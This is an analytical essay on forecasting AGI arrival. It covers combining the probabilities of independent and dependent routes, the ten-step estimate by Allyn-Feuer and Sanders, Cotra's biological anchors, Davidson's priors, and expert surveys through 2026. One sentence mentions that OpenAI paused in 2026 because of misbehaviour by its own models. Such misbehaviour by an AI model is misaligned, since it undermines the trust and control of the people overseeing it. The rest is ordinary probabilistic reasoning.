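The player puts the marble back after every draw. With bet B, the chance of drawing no red in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so the chance of at least one red is about 52 per cent. Yet most people preferred A to B and C to A, choosing the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust it enough, so they underrate B, where that chance is 10 per cent, and overrate C, where it is 90 per cent.

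Bet B resembles the situation with AGI, where one success in several tries is enough. The experiment shows which way people err, but not that they err by much, because the bets differ by only two percentage points.

Bet C creates a problem for Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument, because each route is a chain of steps. If each of emulation's three steps has a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, all three have a 22 per cent chance of succeeding (0.6³). Someone who starts from 60 and adjusts too little will overestimate emulation's chance of success. People may therefore overestimate each route's chance and underestimate the chance that at least one will succeed, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

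*Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) provides better evidence for their claim. In two studies, people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, though it can't be. The pattern of errors suggested that they were averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who averaged a 30 per cent chance of AGI through neural networks and a 10 per cent chance through emulation would give the pair 20 per cent, when the true figure can't be below 30. Hearing about a second, less likely route would therefore make that person less confident of AGI.

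### From separate chances to a total

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by a given date is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the first route's chance, p₂ the second's, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that one route fails, and their product is the chance that all of them do.

If five independent routes to AGI each have a 20 per cent chance of success (the figures here are invented), the probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of AGI is about 67 per cent. If the routes instead always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 per cent, the same as with one route.

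The truth is probably somewhere between these. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a common cause, such as a lasting collapse of society, that stops every route. For each route to keep its overall chance of 20 per cent, it must have a 40 per cent chance if the common cause does not occur. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of AGI is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46 per cent.

This example also helps explain Bostrom's confidence. He assumed that progress continues, which rules out many of the common causes. Under the same assumption, the chance of AGI in the example is 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). A person could consistently say that AGI is very likely if progress continues, but that overall it is slightly more likely not to arrive.

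The chance of AGI can also be higher than the 67 per cent that independence gives, if one route's failure sends money and talent to another. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five routes always succeeds, so AGI is certain even though each route has only a 20 per cent chance. If all we know is that each of the five routes has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of AGI could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent.

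The estimate also depends on how many routes are counted. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent with all five routes, but 49 per cent with only the three that don't depend on another route.

### When one route dominates

Nobody who has compared a language model with a dish of neurons would give them equal chances. Suppose the leading route has a 30 per cent chance and four others have 10, 5, 5 and 2 per cent. If they are independent, the chance of AGI is

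1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 44 per cent.

If the weaker routes succeed only when the strongest one does, the chance that at least one route succeeds stays at 30 per cent. The four extra routes therefore add at most 14 percentage points in this comparison, and half of that comes from the second route.

A different way of writing the total avoids any assumption about independence:

P = p₁ + (1 − p₁)q.

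Here q is the chance that at least one of the other routes succeeds if the leading one fails. In the independent case, q is about 20 per cent, and it applies in the 70 per cent of cases where the leader fails. If the leader's chance of success were 90 per cent, the same four routes would add only 2 points. Extra routes add little when one dominates, because they succeed mostly in cases where AGI would have arrived anyway.

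Estimating q requires imagining why neural networks failed. If they never learned to improve through practice, that wouldn't prevent copying a brain that already does. But a permanent shortage of computing would hinder large emulations too.

Experts disagree about whether the second-best route is worth anything. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports how two groups answered Müller and Bostrom's question about which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46 per cent selected whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities of success, but two people who accept the formula could still get very different totals from it.

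### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Multiplying probabilities can also make AGI look almost impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits its arrival into ten events that all have to happen. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to require large-scale use by 2043.

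They estimated each event's chance on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The last column multiplies the chances together:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance (per cent) | Running product (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60 | 60 |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40 | 24 |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16 | 3.8 |
| Engineers build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60 | 2.3 |
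| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46 | 1.1 |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70 | 0.74 |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90 | 0.67 |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70 | 0.47 |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90 | 0.42 |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95 | 0.40 |

The last five rows are chances of avoiding a delay past 2043, not of avoiding the events themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed about a 10 per cent chance of a severe depression within 20 years and a 50 per cent chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, which makes a 5 per cent risk of delay.

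The cost step lowers their estimated probability of AGI the most. They estimated that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected better hardware to close no more than about two of those orders of magnitude within 15 years. To close the rest, AGI software would have to need only about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They thought this was unlikely but possible, since they were very unsure how much computation AGI needs.

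Carlsmith's much lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eliminates the whole shortfall without any improvement in chips. Raising this step from 16 to 80 per cent would raise the final product from 0.4 to 2 per cent.

### Ways around a step

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach even 10 per cent, the ten steps would need an average chance of about 79 per cent (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1).

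Critics objected that some of the steps are not necessary, because success in one can make up for failure in another. A shop whose sales are above average on half of all days has a 1 in 32 chance of five above-average days in a row. But about half of its weeks will be above average, because one very good day can make up for two poor ones. In the same way, better software could make up for slower chips, and a more capable machine could get useful work out of a clumsier robot. Critics also expected AI that did research to make several of the later steps easier at once.

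Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate part of this, replying that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. They insist only that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips. They also say their estimates account for success at earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

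The second reply is right that if every step is necessary and each estimate correctly assumes the earlier steps, the product is the chance that all of them happen. But it doesn't show that every step is necessary. The cost step allows for a trade-off between software and hardware, and the other steps allow for trade-offs much less. For instance, AGI may not need to learn faster than people, because a machine that learned a trade at human speed could pass the skill on to a million copies.

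If each technical step except cost had an alternative that worked 30 per cent of the time when the step failed, the learning step would rise from 40 to 58 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), and the other three would rise to 72, 72 and 62 per cent. The cost step stays the same because it is part of the contest's definition. The overall probability would then rise from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent. The critics are right about the structure, but alternative paths alone leave the forecast low unless they are very likely to work.

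The two arguments fit together because, as the reply about generic steps shows, having several routes helps only with the steps that differ between them. The first row of the table covers all the different ways of inventing a mind. If there were so many good routes that one was bound to produce the algorithms, that row would rise to 100 per cent, but the product would rise only to 0.67 per cent, because the routes have the remaining steps in common.

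The paper and the optimists differ mostly in how they define AGI. A machine that matched people at cognitive tasks would be AGI even if it cost $1,000 an hour, had no body and existed in one data centre. Multiplying only the paper's odds for the algorithms and the five possible delays gives a probability of about 23 per cent, or 9 per cent if the machine must also learn faster than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not offer this calculation and might choose other odds for it, but they say that AGI is likely in the long run.

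### The steps since 2023

More than three years later, GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and unfamiliar games make the first step look more than 60 per cent likely. That step isn't complete, because models still struggle with judgement and with learning on the job.

The learning step is harder to assess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about skills that people acquire over years from the results of their own actions. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those games show the result of each action immediately. The worry still seems reasonable for jobs such as management, where a decision's results may take years to appear.

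They were probably too pessimistic about cost. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. If the performance of AI chips per dollar kept growing by 49 per cent a year, it would improve about 400-fold in that time (1.49¹⁵). The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than that. But the newest abilities are still expensive, as Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run showed.

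Chip production has also done well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed around 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which would take about 25,000 wafers. One site is therefore already a quarter of the way to their easy case, but this doesn't show whether a billion wafers could be made.

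Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that people would want to slow down as the technology became more powerful. By "AI-caused delay" they partly meant that an expensive superintelligence might warn people to wait. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were instead prompted by misbehaviour by its own models, and they lasted only weeks. No government, war, pandemic or depression has stopped the leading companies, but this is weak evidence about the period to 2043, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk of war to rise as AGI came closer.

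More generous guesses for the technical steps might be 90 per cent for algorithms, 60 per cent each for learning, cost and robots, and 80 per cent for chips and power. With the risks of delay unchanged, the product is about 6 per cent. That is fifteen times their figure, but still low enough to support their point that cheap, universal automation by 2043 depends on many things going right.

### Deadlines and enhanced humans

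Bostrom wrote that several paths "should get there eventually", but he said in the same article that he had no strong opinion about when. He could be right even if none of them gets there by 2040. The formula has to use the same deadline for every route's chance, and an early deadline rules out the slow routes. A child born from an embryo selected in late 2026 would be about 13 in 2040, and the neuroscientists' median date for emulating a human brain is 2125. The many-routes argument therefore adds very little to a forecast for neural networks when the deadline is as early as 2040.

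Later writers also changed the argument's subject from superhuman intelligence to AGI. Vinge and the Singularity Institute meant intelligence greater than any human's, whatever its source, so a genetically enhanced person could count. Such a person isn't a machine and therefore isn't AGI. Three of the institute's five technologies (brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation and genetic engineering) produce enhanced people, which leaves AI and emulation. If each route has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, going from five routes to two lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 67 to 36 per cent. Any help that enhanced people give to engineers should be counted in the chances of those two routes.

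### Longer lists

Listing routes one by one can make AGI seem more likely. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, reports that people judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts. They tend to think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* found that even lawyers judged possible trial outcomes more likely when the descriptions were more detailed.

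This works against Muehlhauser and Salamon's point. People who have never thought about the different routes may underestimate the total probability, but having just read eight chapters about them may lead someone to overestimate it. In some later experiments, however, listing untypical examples made people judge the whole category *less* likely, so a list that opened with neurons playing *Pong* might lower people's estimates for AGI.

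People also tend to underestimate possibilities that a list leaves out. Researchers showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with some branches missing. The mechanics should have moved all the probability of the missing branches to "other problems", but they moved only about half. Forecasters who work from a list of known routes may likewise give too little weight to a method nobody has thought of yet.

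The same habits can bias an estimate based on a list of obstacles in the opposite direction. Suppose ten steps each have a true chance of 90 per cent, but a forecaster who has just read a page about what could go wrong with each one puts them all at 80 per cent. The true chance of completing all ten is about 35 per cent, but the forecaster's estimates imply about 11 per cent.

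## Combining forecasts from different fields

A forecaster could ask AI researchers about neural networks, neuroscientists about emulation and geneticists about embryo selection, and would then have to combine several dates into one. AGI arrives when the first route succeeds, however long the others would have taken, so averaging the dates gives the wrong answer.

### The earliest arrival

A route's *hazard* is the chance that it succeeds in a given year if it has not succeeded before. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent routes have constant yearly hazards of 1, 2 and 0.5 per cent. A route with hazard h succeeds within t years with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. The median time to success, when this probability reaches 50 per cent, is 69, 35 and 139 years for the three routes, an average of 81 years.

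But AGI fails to arrive in a given year only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965.

The combined hazard is therefore about 3.5 per cent, and the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent after 20 years. Averaging the routes' medians instead puts the date about four times as far away. Adding a fourth route with a hazard of 0.1 per cent, and so a median of 693 years, would raise the average to 234 years, even though an extra independent chance of success can only bring AGI closer.

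A shared bottleneck would move the combined median back towards 35 years. Suppose all three routes need the same discovery, and half of the slower routes' successes would come in a year when the fastest route also succeeds. The slower routes then add only half as much to the combined hazard, which is about 2.75 per cent, and the median is 25 years. If they succeed only when the fastest route does, they add nothing and the median is 35 years. The median can't be later than that, because the fastest route has an even chance of succeeding by then on its own. If instead at most one of the routes could succeed by the date in question, their chances would add up and the median would be 16 years.

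Real hazard rates also change over time. The rate for embryo selection starts at almost zero because the children have to grow up first. If the two slower routes in the example had no chance of success for the first 30 years, the combined median would be 33 years instead of 20.

Another problem is that picking the earliest forecast favours those that are too early. Suppose three routes will each take 50 years, and each field's estimate is independently equally likely to be 20 years too low or 20 years too high. The lowest estimate will be 30 years in seven cases out of eight. Within a single route, the bias can run the other way. Emulation needs both good enough scans and good enough models of neurons, so its forecast has to use the later of the two dates, which favours estimates that are too late. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

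### Experts who answer the same question

Most AGI forecasts cover more than one route. The AI researchers who gave a median of 2047 were asked about unaided machines of any kind, so a digital brain would count. The neuroscientists' median for emulating a human was 2125. Averaging the two gives 2086, which is wrong because a slow route doesn't delay a fast one. Treating them as separate chances would count emulation twice, because the 2047 forecast already includes whatever chance the AI researchers gave it.

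This kind of double counting gets worse as the number of experts grows. If three experts each estimate a 30 per cent chance of AGI by any route by 2040, they are giving three opinions about one event. Someone who treated each estimate as the chance of success by a different, independent route would get a combined chance of 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). With ten experts who all estimated 30 per cent, the same mistake would give 97 per cent.

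Opinions about one event do need some kind of average, and there are two common ones. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who puts the chance of something at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 10. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 per cent. The alternative is to average the *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Forecasters usually combine odds with a *geometric mean*, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

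√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/29.8.

That is a probability of about 3.2 per cent.

The choice matters most when somebody gives an extreme answer. If the first expert had said one in 10,000, averaging probabilities would give 5.0 per cent, almost the same as before, while averaging odds would give 0.33 per cent. The lower figure is better if the first expert knows something the other doesn't, but it is far too low if that expert is merely overconfident. A single answer of zero would make the average odds zero, no matter how many people disagreed.

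In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts by 1,300 people about 69 questions in world politics, and averaging the odds was more accurate. It's hard to know how well this applies to AGI, since nobody has a long record of forecasting events that happen once.

Averaging probabilities is exactly right when one of the estimates must be correct and each is equally likely to be that one. In the example, the true figure would be equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent, which averages to 5.5 per cent. This suits competing models better than it suits people, who usually each know part of the truth.

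### Cotra's weights

Cotra's biological anchors are competing models of this kind. Each is a different guess at one number, the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives these weights and typical values:

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15 |
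| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10 |
| More than any of these | not stated | 10 |

The *horizon* is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra's short horizons run up to about 17 minutes of experience, her medium ones up to 12 days, and her long ones up to 32 years.

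The weights add up to 100 per cent because only one anchor can give the true requirement. If each anchor's typical value were exact, a company that could afford the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP would have enough under the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors. These have a combined weight of 60 per cent, so the company would have a 60 per cent chance of being able to train transformative AI. Cotra instead used a range of values for each anchor and forecast how quickly companies would be able to afford them. She put the chance at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

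Spreading the weight over several anchors did not protect Cotra's forecast from an error that affected all of them. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at 200 per cent. Over five years, that rate gives a 243-fold improvement instead of a fourfold one, whichever anchor is right. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate earlier, to about 2040.

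The forecast also covers only one route, which is training a very large model. Cotra therefore thought that it underestimated the chances for late dates, by which time researchers would probably have found other ways. Her figures can be combined with the neuroscientists' forecasts for emulation, because the two cover different routes. The neuroscientists' medians were 10 per cent by 2075 and 50 per cent by 2125, and a straight line between these gives about 30 per cent by 2100. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2100 is

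1 − 0.22 × 0.70 ≈ 85 per cent,

compared with 78 per cent for large models alone. By 2050 emulation adds very little. If its chance by then is 2 per cent, the total rises from 47 to 48. The two forecasts use different definitions of success and Cotra's is out of date, so these totals only illustrate the method.

### Learning from years of failure

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson based a forecast of AGI only on the fact that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. He deliberately ignored how anyone might build it.

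He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one try, the 64 years of failure give a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by then.

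Laplace's rule starts too high. Before any failures, it gives AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving within a year, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number based on how often comparable projects succeed, such as ambitious technologies that scientists seriously try to build. His central choice was 300, which gives a 1/364 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 4 per cent chance by 2036. He calls this kind of starting estimate a *semi-informative prior* because it uses a little knowledge about similar projects but none about how AI works.

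Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364, so past failure is weak evidence against AGI, although it is commonly cited as such. Anyone who thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is far below 4 per cent must have expected it to be very difficult from the start.

Besides counting years as tries, Davidson counted growth in researcher-years and in the computing used, both of which were rising fast. These two methods gave a chance of AGI by 2036 of 8 and 15 per cent respectively. He gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30 per cent, with 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each fitted the failure so far. This gave 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other choices that he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent by 2036.

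Dividing AI research into routes would be a mistake here unless the starting chance for each route were lowered too. Giving each of five routes a starting chance of 1/300 would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 per cent to about 19 per cent, only because one history of research had been treated as five separate ones. The estimate is also meant as a starting point, to which people should add evidence about actual progress, and there has been a lot of such evidence since 2020.

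### Simulating the routes together

Forecasters can also model each route separately and use a computer program to estimate when the first one will succeed. The program picks random but plausible values for the unknowns, such as how fast chips will improve, how much computation a brain does and how much detail an emulation needs. It then works out when each route would succeed with those values, records the earliest date and starts again with new values. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded dates show how likely AGI is to arrive by any given year.

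In the first of three hypothetical repetitions, chips improve quickly, and neural networks succeed in 2035 and emulation in 2070. In the second, chips improve slowly, and the dates are 2060 and 2150. In the third, neural networks never learn to do without human judgement, but emulation succeeds in 2090. The earliest dates for AGI are therefore 2035, 2060 and 2090. Emulation affects the earliest date only in the third repetition, where AGI would not arrive without it.

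This method handles shared bottlenecks without a separate correction, because when the program selects slow progress in chips, all the routes that depend on chips slow down together. The method can't represent a dependence that the programmer left out, such as investors abandoning all AI research after one company fails.

The program also needs an entry for methods nobody has invented yet. A rough way to estimate the chance of a new one is to count how often they have appeared in the past. If researchers came up with about six serious approaches between 1956 and 2021, that is about one every 11 years, or a 9 per cent chance each year. The chance that a new approach would produce AGI is a guess, as are many of the other inputs, including how quickly neuroscientists could turn better scans into working models. Running the program thousands of times doesn't make these guesses more accurate.

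### What experts favoured in 2012 and 2013

An expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive "by any route" should depend on what that person thinks of each route. Müller and Bostrom looked for this connection by sending a questionnaire to 549 people, 170 of whom replied. The four groups surveyed were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors, 29 of whom replied.

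On average, respondents ticked nearly five of the listed approaches. The table compares some of their choices with what those approaches had delivered by late 2026:

| Approach | Share who ticked it (per cent) | Contribution by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9 | Tests of reasoning, but few parts of the leading models |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0 | A pattern for memory and decisions in language-model agents |
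| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0 | Little since convolutional networks |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6 | The core of every leading system |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3 | Essential for training them |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5 | Essential for training them |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0 | A model of some of a fly's reflexes |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0 | Better programs, with a language model's help |
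| Logic-based systems | 21.3 | Checking proofs that neural networks write |

The experts underrated neural networks, though not hugely. The survey began in November 2012, weeks after a neural network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many respondents had probably not yet realized how much that result mattered. About a third also selected methods that were still completely unknown.

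The AGI conference group favoured emulation far more than the most cited authors did. The AGI group gave a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions by 2040, and the most cited authors gave the same chance by 2050, a small gap for groups with such different views of the routes. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave.

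One explanation is that respondents didn't work out their dates route by route. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions tend to put AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. But with so few respondents and so many boxes ticked, a weak connection would have been easy to miss.

The survey also shows why the choice of average matters for dates. Across all respondents, the median for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years. The mean excludes the seven people who answered "never".

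### Doubts about scaling

More recent surveys include direct questions about the leading route. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

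Researchers can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect AGI soon. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In the survey, 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 per cent were sure that current methods were enough. But 66 per cent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 18 per cent of the researchers held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think that it has already happened.

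Nobody can yet say whether the AAAI respondents were right. In early 2025, "current approaches" may or may not have included the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that have produced most of the progress since. If the term did include them, the respondents' doubts look less reasonable now, although AI may still need a new idea to learn a job through practice.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

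Published dates for AGI now differ by more than twenty years. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI could be five to ten years away. He now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

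At the other end, the experts on a forecasting panel called LEAP gave a median of 2050. They used a demanding definition of AGI, which Lee describes as beating professionals in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by then is about 40 per cent.

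Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight when forecasting next year's progress. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the remaining obstacles may be harder than the ones models have just overcome.

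The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes one of the most detailed models. It forecasts when a milestone on the way to AGI will arrive, the *automated coder*. This is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The August 2026 update predicted the date from METR's time horizons, the leading company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

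The simplest version of the last method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. One of his colleagues put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent.

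The three measurements gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and all three track the progress of large neural networks. The group sensibly combines them as a weighted mixture, like Cotra's anchors, rather than counting them as three chances of success.

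None of these forecasts gives separate chances for neural networks, emulation and other routes, so it is difficult to know how they should change if networks stall. Suppose two people each put the chance of AGI by 2060 at 60 per cent. The first gives networks a 58 per cent chance and the other routes about a 5 per cent chance if networks fail (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60). The second gives networks a 40 per cent chance and the other routes a 33 per cent chance if networks fail (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.33 ≈ 0.60). If both learned that networks could not succeed by 2060, the first should lower their forecast to about 5 per cent and the second to 33 per cent.
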